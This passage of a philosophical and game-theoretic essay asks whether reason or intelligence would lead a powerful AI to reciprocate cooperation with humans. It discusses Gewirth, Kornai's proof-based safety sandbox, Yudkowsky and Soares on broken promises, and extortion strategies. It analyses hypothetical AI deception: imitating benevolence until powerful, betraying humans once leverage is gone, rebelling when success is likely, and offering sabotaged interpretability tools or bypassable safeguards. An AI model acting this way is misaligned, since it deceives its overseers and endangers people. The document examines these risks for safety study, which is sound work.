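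Most of the controversy concerns step 4. The Pomona College course handout *Gewirth's Argument* (2019) reconstructs Gewirth's defence of it as follows. Suppose I deny that others ought to leave my freedom alone. Then I accept that they may interfere with it, and therefore that I may be left without it. But I have already accepted that I must have it, so I contradict myself.

Bernard Williams rejected this step in the 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Beyleveld's *Williams' False Dilemma* lists three objections:

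- My needing something gives me a reason to act, but does not in itself give anyone else one.
- If wanting my freedom gave me a right to it, then wanting my particular projects to succeed should give me a right to that too.
- I can want others not to interfere without holding that interference is either forbidden or permitted.

The last objection undermines the defence in the handout, which assumes that I must permit whatever I do not forbid. An agent with no moral rules neither permits nor forbids anything. A chess player needs to keep her king safe whatever her plan is, and she would be confused if she did not try to. But she is not confused in thinking that her opponent may attack it and has no obligation to leave it alone.

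Beyleveld replies by imagining two agents, Albert and Brenda. Albert can't think of himself as the particular agent he is without also thinking of himself as an agent. If he understands what being an agent involves, he must hold that he ought to defend his freedom and well-being against unwanted interference. This "ought" rests on properties that Brenda also has. Beyleveld concludes that each of them must defend both Albert's freedom and Brenda's.

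It isn't clear that this follows. Albert can accept that Brenda has the same reason to defend her freedom as he has to defend his, without having any reason to defend hers. The same reason can apply to every agent and be a reason for each to look after itself, just as each player in a chess game has a reason to protect their own king.

### From my right to yours

Williams accepted the final inference. If being an agent is enough to give me a right, it must be enough to give you one.

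An agent could try to avoid the conclusion by giving a narrower ground for its claim. A very capable AI system might say that it has rights because it is highly intelligent, and that humans therefore lack them. But on Gewirth's premises, the system claimed freedom because it needed freedom to act, and it would need freedom just as much if it were less intelligent. Its intelligence therefore can't be the ground of its claim.

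This answer works only against an agent that has already claimed a right. An agent that merely wants its freedom and intends to defend it has made no claim that others could share.

### Hooker's argument from reasons

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion without first establishing rights. It starts from the idea that the validity of reasoning does not depend on who does it. If I think certain reasons justify my action, I must think they justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply. This leads to a generalization principle: I must be able to believe rationally that my reasons are consistent with everyone who has the same reasons acting as I do.

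Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give the example of stealing a watch from a shop. My reasons are that I want it and can get away with taking it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would tighten its security and I could not get away with it. The plan therefore fails the test. In their notation, agent *a* may do A for reasons C only if

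◇ₐ P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means that agent *x* takes reasons C to justify doing A. P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe it. So to pass the test, *a* must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while *a*'s own reasons still held and *a* still acted on them. Unlike Hofstadter's superrationality, the test does not assume that others will choose as *a* does.

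In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whether defecting satisfies the generalization principle depends on the agent's reasons. Suppose it defects because its partner will cooperate and it can get 5. If both players defected for that reason, neither would get 5, so the plan violates the principle. But suppose it defects because defecting gets it more whatever its partner does. That remains true when both defect, since each gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by cooperating, so the plan satisfies the principle. An agent that follows causal decision theory defects for this second reason, so the generalization principle alone does not stop it.

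Kim and colleagues add a utilitarian principle. Among the plans that pass their other tests, an agent must choose one that it can rationally believe will produce the most total welfare. If the points in the prisoner's dilemma measure welfare, the agent should maximize the combined payoff, which means cooperating whatever its partner does. Unconditional cooperation is more generous than reciprocity and easy to exploit. The principle also assumes that the agent values something like happiness for its own sake, whoever has it. An agent that cares only about its own happiness, or about something else, can reject that assumption without contradicting itself.

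Hooker also derives a duty to respect other agents' autonomy. If I interfere with your plans for certain reasons, you could have the same reasons to interfere with mine, so I would be endorsing interference with my own plans. The chess player's case raises doubts about this too, because she can admit that her opponent has equally good reasons to attack her without wanting the attack to succeed. Hooker does allow one conditional response that resembles tit for tat. Tying up a burglar does not violate the burglar's autonomy if the burglar would do the same in your position.

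Hooker concludes that a truly autonomous machine must be ethical. This follows partly from his definitions, because he counts behaviour as action only if coherent reasons can explain it, and he thinks unethical behaviour has no coherent reasons. A machine that skilfully harmed people would therefore not count as autonomous, but it would be just as dangerous. Hooker recognises that attempts to build autonomous machines may produce some "clever scoundrels", and he recommends safeguards against malfunction.

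### Kornai's proposal

In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), András Kornai proposed using Gewirth's argument to guarantee that artificial general intelligence would not threaten humanity's existence. He wants Gewirth's principle to bind AGI in the same way that a mathematical proof does. No AGI, however intelligent and whatever its goals, will ever use a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, because mathematicians have proved it impossible.

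Kornai looks to mathematics because no physical safeguard seems reliable enough. He assumes that an AGI could perform up to 10⁵⁶ logical operations a year, a limit based on the shortest meaningful unit of time in physics. Natural mass extinctions happen about once every 10⁸ years. To be no more dangerous than that, an AGI could make at most one fatal error in 10⁶⁴ operations, but the best measurements in physics are accurate to only about one part in 10¹².

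The analogy with geometry fails because the proof that no one can square the circle limits what an agent can do, while Gewirth's argument, if sound, limits only what an agent can consistently believe. Any agent can still violate Gewirth's principle, and people do so every day. Kornai nevertheless thinks that a flawless version of the argument would override the independence of intelligence and goals for any AGI able to understand it.

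Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori develop the proposal in *Safety without alignment* (2023). They argue that people disagree too much about values for "human values" to be a clear target, and that a system gets better at escaping imposed constraints as it becomes more capable. If a system's ethics depended on its rationality, they argue, its safety would increase with its capability, which they call a "safety dividend".

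They propose to develop such systems in a sandbox where a system can act only by using theorem provers and can output only verified proofs. The tasks would progress from manipulating formulas, through word problems and ordinary mathematics, to moral reasoning. They say that much of this is still a research plan.

### The machine-checked proof

In 2014 Kornai called for someone to turn Gewirth's argument into a formal proof. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller did so with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their first version, *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), proved that each agent must accept "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In April 2019 they added a proof that each agent must accept that *every* agent has this right. Their paper *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*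 (2019) reports that an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second.

The computer verified that the conclusion follows from the premises. There are nine premises about agency and related concepts, in addition to the rules of the logic of obligation that the proof uses. Three are plainly Gewirth's: an agent's purposes are good for it, whatever it needs for something good is also good for it, and it needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. Two more state that an agent can have freedom and well-being and can also lack them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to supply or amend the other four:

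- **Agency is essential.** Anyone who is an agent from their own point of view is an agent from everyone's.
- **Necessary goods create obligations.** If something is possible, and is good for an agent almost by definition, then it ought to be the case.
- **Ought implies ought to can.** If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. The familiar rule that "ought" implies "can" was not enough.
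- **Interference.** Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not actually possible.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the issues they found and fixed as minor, but the premise about necessary goods seems more serious because it amounts to the disputed step from need to right. In the comments on their proof, *Theory GewirthArgument*, they call this premise the weakest implicit one they could find. It moves from what is good *for one agent* to an obligation that is not relative to any agent. It also applies to every individual from every point of view, so an agent that accepts it has already accepted that other agents' necessary goods create obligations. An egoist would reject it. The formalisation therefore makes the gap that Williams identified easier to see, but does not close it.

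Because the premise about interference is a biconditional, it also has the odd consequence that if an earthquake makes my well-being impossible, somebody has interfered with me. The proof defines a right as an obligation on others not to interfere, so it does not establish Gewirth's further duty to help.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used software to check that their premises do not contradict each other. The software found a case in which all the premises are true, but that case contains only one individual, so it doesn't show that several agents' rights can all be respected at once.

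Kornai planned a proof that relied on no axioms beyond logic, but this argument needs further premises, and an agent can avoid the conclusion by rejecting one of them. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, suggest a more modest use for such work. A separate ethical reasoner would check an AI system's proposed actions against a formal theory before the system carried them out. This check could be useful even if the system itself found the theory unconvincing, but the restraint would then come from the system's designers.

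### If the proof were flawless

Kornai acknowledges that three difficulties would remain even if Gewirth's argument were flawless.

One problem is whether an AGI would recognise humans as agents. People have often denied others their rights by calling them subhuman, and an AGI might similarly decide that humans are not agents. Kornai suggests that humans could set a better example in how they treat one another, that developers could build the ability to recognise agents deep into AI systems, or that someone might prove that every agent must have this ability. Nobody has yet produced such a proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller derive a result that they describe as a kind of ability to recognise other agents, but it follows from their assumption that agency is the same from every point of view. The result doesn't explain how a machine would identify agents.

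Hooker thinks that if we choose to deal with a machine as an agent, by asking for its reasons and responding to them, we are committed to regarding it as one. The same should apply to an AI system that deals with humans in this way. But the system might choose not to deal with humans as agents, and Hooker is not certain that Gewirth's argument is valid beyond human agents.

Kornai's second worry is that the logic may be unreliable. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the error in it until 1890. Kornai counts three such long-hidden errors among at most three million papers in mathematics and physics, which implies an error rate of at least one in a million, far higher than one in 10⁶⁴. Machine checking makes mistakes in the steps much less likely, but it can't show that the premises are true.

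The third difficulty is that an agent can function well despite a contradiction. Kornai observes that people think "I know I shouldn't, but" when they face a slice of cheesecake, and then carry on with their lives. Engineers can also build systems that keep working when their data are inconsistent. A rational agent has reason to remove a contradiction that makes it worse at achieving its goals. But an AGI with a confused view of rights could still be excellent at engineering and planning, so it might have little reason to resolve the confusion.

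E. J. Bond complained that Gewirth's argument would turn wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai hopes that wickedness is a kind of incompetence, because more competent AGIs would then restrain less competent ones. He would like a theorem showing that no system of logic can prove more than a certain basic system unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. AGIs that rejected the principle would then be worse at reasoning. Kornai admits that this is speculative. Even with such a theorem, an AGI could prove the principle, keep the advantage in reasoning, and still ignore the principle when choosing what to do.

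Kornai and colleagues call this gap between proving and acting "Hume's problem", after Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. They expect advanced systems to combine a part that makes deductions with a part that learns to maximize some quantity. The deductive part might derive Gewirth's principle while the learning part determines what the system does. They do not claim to know which part should have control, and propose testing different designs in the sandbox. If developers have to put the deductive part in charge, the system will respect others partly because they built it to act on its moral conclusions, since the proof alone could not make it do so.

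## The view that reciprocity pays only toward partners with leverage

The most serious critics of the general claim accept that rational agents often have good reason to return cooperation, but deny that this reason applies to every partner. In particular, they deny that it would lead an AI system far more capable than humans to return their cooperation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated this view in a few lines that readers of the forum LessWrong discussed in early 2026. People had been asking ChatGPT to draw how they treated it, which raised the question of whether chatbots repay good treatment. Yudkowsky wrote that reciprocity in humans is "an executing adaptation", meaning an evolved behaviour that people carry out whether or not it benefits them in a given case. He thinks reciprocity is strategic for other minds only if they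 follow logical decision theory and their partners have negotiating power and can predict such agents well enough.

### The three conditions

The conditions are easiest to see in a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the partner predicts the agent's move and then makes the same move.

The partner has already made its prediction, so an agent that follows causal decision theory defects, while one that follows logical decision theory may cooperate.

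The partner's skill at prediction matters because even a logical decision theorist gains from cooperating only if the partner is right more than 5/7 of the time. The same threshold applies to agents who reason alike.

Suppose a partner predicts the agent perfectly but has no leverage, or negotiating power, because it is too weak to affect the agent. Whatever the partner does, the agent gets 5 for taking what it wants and 3 for sharing, so it takes what it wants. Logical decision theory changes how the agent works out the results of cooperating, but doesn't make it value cooperation for its own sake.

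One LessWrong reader objected that Yudkowsky must have meant one-shot encounters, since many other agents have a reason to reciprocate when they meet repeatedly. Another replied that negotiating power already covers repeated encounters, because it includes the ability to alter future ones. But Yudkowsky's wording requires all three conditions, and a causal decision theorist playing repeatedly against tit for tat meets neither of the first two. At δ = 0.9, the agent still does best by cooperating, even though tit for tat makes no predictions.

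The objection is correct, and Yudkowsky's statement is too strong if it is meant to cover repeated play. Repetition can replace the first two conditions because a partner that responds to what the agent has done doesn't need to predict it. Repetition can't replace the third, leverage, because a partner whose responses don't affect the agent gives the agent no reason to behave differently. The case against the general claim therefore rests mostly on leverage.

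### Why people keep promises

If reciprocity is only sometimes strategic, it needs explaining why people so often keep their word when nobody could punish them for breaking it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give what they call the standard explanation in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A good reputation helps people who will make deals with each other repeatedly, but its benefits lie far in the future. Natural selection has trouble producing genes that make someone keep only the promises that matter to their reputation, and could more easily produce a general distaste for lying and cheating.

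A general taste for cooperation can also be a sensible response to uncertainty. Suppose a creature can't tell whether it will meet a partner again, and the partner cooperates until someone defects and then retaliates forever. If the relationship lasts, with δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. If they never meet again, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5. Defecting in a lasting relationship therefore loses the creature 16 points, while cooperating in a single meeting loses it 2, so it should cooperate whenever the chance of a lasting relationship is above 1 in 9.

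Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated selection under this kind of uncertainty in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* and found that it produced agents who were generous even in one-shot encounters. Zefferman disputes this explanation in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, arguing that the mechanism can account for human psychology about norms, but not for cooperation between people who meet once.

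An agent that calculates case by case would also cooperate at odds of 1 in 9. Unlike the generous creature, it would defect when it had good evidence that the two would meet only once. If the chance of a lasting relationship is 1 in 100, defecting is worth about 5.1 and cooperating about 3.3. A creature with a fixed distaste for cheating loses that difference, which an agent able to judge each case can avoid.

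Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a sufficiently capable AI to get the practical benefits that honour gives humans, such as protecting a valuable reputation, without having anything like honour. They also point out that humans honour agreements inconsistently. Keeping deals with strangers is not universal across cultures, and European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. In repeated-game terms, the colonists were in the last round. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge counterexamples, such as rulers who generously rewarded foreign supporters.

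The same doubts apply to kindness. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares considers the suggestion that training an AI among other agents might give it real concern for them, much as evolution did for us. One argument for this is that people can often detect those who only pretend to care, and pretenders do worse. Soares replies that an agent could become a trusted ally without partly adopting other people's goals, for example by building a record of honesty or making its thinking easy to inspect.

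Soares also suspects that human empathy depends on a quirk of our brains, which seem to model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves. That would make it easy for us to feel pain at the thought of someone else's pain. An AI that modeled humans very differently from itself might respond to the same training quite differently. An AI that did acquire some kindness might later reflect on it, notice that a different strategy is better according to abstract game theory, and remove it.

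These arguments are less decisive about what training will produce. Language models learn from a vast amount of writing by people with a sense of honour, so they may pick up something like it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals for this reason. They expect the disposition to fail in a superintelligence, but that forecast is about systems very different from any that people can test now.

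### Whether intelligence changes goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we cannot count on a very intelligent agent coming to care about others simply because it understands more. Under his *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent agent could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

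Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Some philosophers think rationality requires more than these skills. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and Bostrom's thesis is only about such skills.

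The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. It also concerns only which minds are possible, so it doesn't establish which ones developers are likely to build.

Bostrom draws support from Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs did motivate whoever held them, an agent could have desires strong enough to override them, or be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

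A common objection is that a system better than humans at every kind of reasoning would also be better at moral reasoning, and so would see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the system might see this and not care. It could write excellent ethics papers and still have no motive to act on their conclusions, since giving up its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

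Dung also answers a more technical argument by the mathematician Olle Häggström. If there are objective moral truths, we can know them, and sincerely judging that one ought to do something always brings some motivation to do it, then a superintelligence would apparently have to be moved by morality. Many philosophers take these premises seriously. In a 2020 survey, 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41 percent towards the link between judgement and motivation. Dung replies that this link is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI calls killing wrong and then kills everyone, philosophers who believe in the link will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the link would not have prevented the killing.

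How developers train AI provides some evidence that a system's abilities are independent of its goals. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward that someone else has specified, and it can become very skilful at maximizing a pointless one. Dung cites video game systems that learned to circle endlessly, collecting rewards, instead of playing the game as intended. Dung says it is an open question whether a system could learn all the abilities a superintelligence needs no matter which reward it was trained on.

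People seem to find it hard to believe that intelligence and moral motivation are independent. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports experiments in which participants inferred from a machine's intelligence that it had moral motivation.

The orthogonality thesis contradicts Chaubard's hope that an intelligent agent would outgrow a trivial goal, and it challenges the idea that an AI would obey Gewirth's proof just because it understood it. It does not affect the argument from repetition, which works for almost any goal. An agent that wanted only paperclips would return cooperation if doing so produced more paperclips. The remaining question is when it would.

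### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman (2010) identify three routes by which greater intelligence might make an AI treat humans well. The AI might benefit from doing so, have acquired a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each route is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately prepare for it.

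The first route requires leverage. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010), which describes a talk by Fox, argues that benevolence of this kind depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the agent. LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), an encyclopedia entry that Fox helped to write, limits it to cases where humans and the AI have roughly equal power. That limit is probably too strict, since even a weak partner may have something a strong one needs, but the partner must have some power to reward or punish.

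Fox illustrates the limits of this route with how humans treat other animals, especially horses. Cannon replies that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. But this doesn't support the first route, because horses have gained no new power over people. Some people have come to care about animals for their own sake, which is the third route.

On the second route, an AI becomes benevolent while it still needs partners and remains so afterwards. Bostrom describes how this could be rational. An agent may lose good deals if others do not trust it to do its part, so it could make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. This is a more precise version of the edit that MacIntosh attributed to Gauthier's constrained maximizer, and it too benefits the agent only if others can see it.

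The third route requires the AI either to start with concern for humans or to develop it. The LessWrong entry describes a moral shift, credited to Immanuel Kant, in which someone who was kind for advantage comes to value kindness in itself. Following Fox and Shulman, the entry judges this shift unlikely in a powerful AI, because changing its goals usually makes an agent less likely to achieve its current ones. Most starting goals would not provide concern for humans either. Cannon reports Fox's argument that simple goals could lead an AI to use up things humans value, while complex goals could favour any of a huge number of arrangements of the universe's atoms, very few of which would leave humans alive.

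Cannon doubts that a superintelligence would be so rigid, because humans and even existing programs have competing goals whose influence changes with the context. He also questions whether a system that destroyed the conditions for pursuing its own goal would be superintelligent. It probably would not be, but pursuing most goals need not require people. Cannon agrees with Fox that designers should not rely on benevolence to emerge.

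### How much leverage is enough

We can measure the effect of leverage by changing one payoff in the repeated game. In the usual version, an agent that betrays a partner gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. But an agent that is not so dependent on its partner might do better afterwards, because it can replace the partner with machines or simply take what it used to trade for. Call its payoff in each round after the betrayal P′. With a partner that never forgives, P′ takes the place of P in the earlier threshold for permanent retaliation, so continued cooperation is at least as good as betrayal when

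δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P′).

The partner's leverage is R − P′, the amount the agent loses in each round once cooperation ends. At δ = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 30.

| P′ | Leverage per round | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Value of betrayal at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 23 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 27.5 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 30.2 |
| 3 | 0 | None below 1 | 32 |

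Once P′ reaches 3, the agent does better by betraying its partner, however patient or intelligent it is. The betrayal earns it 2 extra points, and afterwards it gets at least as much alone as it got from cooperating.

Cooperating with a weak partner can still be rational if P′ is a little below 3. With leverage of only 0.1 per round, cooperation is still the better choice if δ is above about 0.95, and an AI that expects to exist for a very long time might be extremely patient. In some models, weak parties also keep some value for strong ones, which would stop P′ from reaching 3. On the other hand, the payoff from betrayal may be far more than 5. If it is 100, even the original leverage of 2 per round sustains cooperation only when δ is at least 0.98.

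A partner can also lose its leverage over time. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.9 knows that from some future round it will be able to get 4 per round alone, and that its partner will cooperate until betrayed. The agent's best plan is to cooperate until the last round before that change, then defect in that round. Until then, it would behave exactly like a reliable reciprocator. A partner who knew when the change was coming would have reason to stop cooperating sooner, as in any game with a known last round.

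This danger is why Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental reasons for good behaviour. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with humans for as long as that produces the most digits. If destroying humanity would later produce more, its behaviour will change at once. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues similarly warn in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they become powerful.

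The prospects for cooperation are better with less powerful systems. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI's choice between cooperation and conflict depends on how much it expects to gain from each. A system that might lose a conflict has less reason to start one. Suppose that successful rebellion is worth 50, the value of exploiting a helpless partner forever at δ = 0.9, and that failed rebellion is worth nothing because humans shut the system down. If cooperation is worth 30, rebellion pays only if its chance of success is above 60 percent.

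### Why a promise would not be enough

Humans have the most leverage over an AI before it becomes superintelligent, so they might try to bargain with it then. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a laboratory that has built an AI and could still shut it down. A reckless developer is two months away from building another AI that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The laboratory offers to let its AI grow into a superintelligence if the AI promises to spend a good share of the universe's resources on a future that humans would want. Both sides would gain from the deal, so the AI has good reason to agree.

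Once the AI no longer needs the laboratory, keeping the promise would use up some of its resources, and nobody could punish it for refusing. A causal decision theorist would break the promise, while a logical decision theorist would ask whether the humans' decision to release it had depended on whether it would keep its word.

Let *x* be the chance that the humans release the AI if it is going to keep its promise, and *y* the chance that they release it if it is going to break it. Suppose the AI has promised a share *s* of everything it will control, and gets nothing if it stays locked up. Keeping the promise is the better policy only if

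*x*(1 − *s*) > *y*.

If the humans cannot tell a keeper from a breaker, *x* and *y* are equal, and breaking the promise is better however small *s* is. To be sure of half the universe, the humans would have to be more than twice as likely to release a keeper as a breaker. To be sure of 1 percent, they would have to be only slightly more likely to release a keeper, which suggests that humans should ask for little.

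Humans may not get even a small share. The two probabilities describe how humans would treat this particular AI, and a superintelligence could later work out whether they had examined anything that would have exposed it. If it concluded that they were guessing, it would have no reason to give them anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who thinks that more than 80 percent of the cars work might conclude that buying is a good bet. But if the sellers can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones, and the buyer's estimate will no longer hold for the cars on offer. Being desperate for a car doesn't help the buyer, who has to learn to tell which cars work.

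An AI could offer to help with this, but humans would have to judge whether its help was honest. It might supply a tool for reading its mind that hides what matters, or design a safeguard that it knows how to bypass. It might also be sincere but mistaken, since a young AI may not know how it will reason once it is far more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare its promise to one made by a four-year-old, which few people would still feel bound by as adults.

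Bargaining has a further problem as a safety plan. To confirm that a superintelligence would later use its resources for their benefit, humans would have to understand its goals and reasoning in great depth. If they understood it that well, they could perhaps build an AI that wanted to benefit them in the first place, and would not need the bargain.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not mean this as permission for humans to cheat. They object to people who promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer with no intention of paying. They think people should deal fairly with anything that can make an agreement, whether or not it is conscious, and should refuse deals they do not expect the other side to keep.

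### Cooperation that leaves humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the traditional conclusion that two superintelligences would both defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each would have a strong incentive to find a way to cooperate, and each might be able to read the other's mind well enough to verify a promise, as FairBot does in a much simpler setting. They could also build a third superintelligence that both understood and trusted, transfer power to it in small steps, and have it carry out their agreement.

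This view accepts much of what supporters of the general claim believe. Highly capable agents may well discover how to cooperate with one another, even where defection is the rational choice under ordinary game theory. But such an AI could keep every promise to partners able to check its reasoning and break its promises to everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares think a realistic AI would behave more like this than like a consistent liar, and that it would have no reason to keep its promises to humans.

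## Whether reasoning can pick reciprocity among many stable strategies

Leverage gives an agent a reason to care how its partner will respond, but the agent cannot infer from leverage alone what response to expect. Two equally powerful agents who meet repeatedly can settle into mutual cooperation, mutual defection or many arrangements in between, all of which are equilibria. Anyone who thinks reason leads to reciprocity has to explain how an agent could choose among these equilibria by reasoning.

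### The folk theorem

The general result, which game theorists call the folk theorem, covers any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by some pattern of moves and that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself. If δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium produces those payoffs. Programs that read each other's code can reach the same range of payoffs, which in our prisoner's dilemma is every feasible pair in which both players get more than 1.

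The online textbook chapter *Repeated Games* proves this with a general form of permanent retaliation. The players follow some pattern, and if either departs from it, both defect forever. Suppose the pattern gives a player an average of *v* in each round, and it could get at most 5 by departing. Departing does not pay if

δ ≥ (5 − *v*)/(5 − 1).

For mutual cooperation, *v* is 3 and the threshold is 1/2. A player who gets only 1.5 per round will still keep to the deal if δ is at least 0.875, and one who gets 1.1 will do so if δ is at least 0.975. So worse deals can be stable when the players are more patient.

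At δ = 0.9, a deal that is bad for B can still be stable. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds A defects and B cooperates. A then averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. In an even round, going along is worth 14.2 in total to B, and refusing is worth 10, because both players then defect forever. In an odd round, going along is worth 15.8 to B and cheating is worth 14. B therefore does best to accept the deal, even if it thinks the deal is unfair, and A has no reason to change it.

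Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every δ, while mutual cooperation needs a δ of at least 1/2, so choosing between them by stability would slightly favour defection.

Rasmusen (1992) shows that even subgame perfection, the stricter test that tit for tat failed, barely restricts what players do over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Almost any sequence of moves over a thousand rounds would be consistent with both agents being rational.

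### Extortion

The unfair deal between A and B lasts only because both expect it. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that one player can also impose such a split alone. Its extortion strategies keep the player's gain at a fixed multiple of the partner's, whatever the partner does. A player's gain here is its average payoff above the 1 that mutual defection brings, in a game long enough for discounting not to matter.

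In their worked example, the multiple, or extortion factor, is 3. The extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the probability in the second column.

| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | Own gain minus 3 times partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
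| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the result with determinants, but a quicker argument also works. The third column gives the change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating from one round to the next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. That chance cannot keep rising or falling forever, so the changes average zero in the long run. Each change is 1/26 of the number beside it in the last column, so the last column also averages zero. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times its partner's.

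This means the partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much, and it does best by cooperating in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3(7/11) + 5(4/11), or about 3.73, while the partner averages 3(7/11), or about 1.91. A greedier extortioner could get closer to 4.33, but its partner's payoff would fall towards 1, leaving the partner hardly any reason to cooperate.

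How well extortion works depends on the partner. A partner that only adjusts its play to improve its own score will drift towards full cooperation, and Press and Dyson note that the extortioner can then leave its strategy running. A partner that realises the extortioner could change its strategy may defect, accepting 1 per round for a while in the hope of better terms. The players are then in much the same position as people splitting $10 in the experiments on intrinsic reciprocity, where one person makes an offer and the other can refuse it at a cost to both.

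*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people gave in to extortionate computer programs. More than half of these programs averaged more than they would have got from mutual cooperation. Extortion outperformed generosity when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer.

Extortion can fail, although some early commentary treated it as unbeatable. The mathematician Mike Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that tit for tat is the fair member of the same family, with a factor of 1. Tit for tat makes both players' gains over mutual defection equal, while an extortioner with a factor of 3 makes its own gain three times the other player's. When the two meet, both rules can hold only if both gains are zero, so the players end up defecting.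 Two extortioners also end up defecting against each other.

This result counts against the claim that intelligence leads to reciprocity. An agent has a reason to extort its partner if it can predict how the partner learns, and it is most likely to be able to do so when it is the more intelligent of the two.

### What the agent expects

An agent's best strategy depends on which partner it thinks it has. The table compares three plans at δ = 0.9. Under the third plan, testing, the agent defects in the first round. If the partner defected too, the agent defects forever. If the partner cooperated, the agent cooperates once to see whether the partner retaliates. It then cooperates forever with a partner that retaliated and defects forever against one that did not.

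| Agent's plan | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| Test first | 29.3 | 10 | 48.2 |

If we ignore testing and assume the partner plays tit for tat with probability *p* and otherwise always defects, tit for tat is better than constant defection when *p* is above the 1/17 found earlier.

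Now suppose the partner always cooperates with probability *c* and otherwise plays tit for tat. Constant defection is better when

50*c* + 14(1 − *c*) > 30, or *c* > 4/9.

If the partner could be a tit-for-tat player, a constant defector or an unconditional cooperator, tit for tat is better than constant defection when 16 times the probability of a tit-for-tat player exceeds the probability of a constant defector plus 20 times the probability of an unconditional cooperator. The probability of an unconditional cooperator therefore counts against reciprocating 20 times as heavily as an equal probability of a constant defector.

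The option of testing further weakens the case for tit for tat. When the alternative is a constant defector, tit for tat beats testing only if *p* is above 10/17, or about 59 percent. When the alternative is an unconditional cooperator, testing beats tit for tat as soon as *c* is above 1/27. The much lower threshold of 1 in 17 therefore applies only if the agent must choose between tit for tat and constant defection, or if the retaliating partner never forgives. An agent that defects first loses at least 16 points against an unforgiving partner but only 0.7 against tit for tat, so forgiveness gives partners less reason to cooperate at first.

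### A known last round

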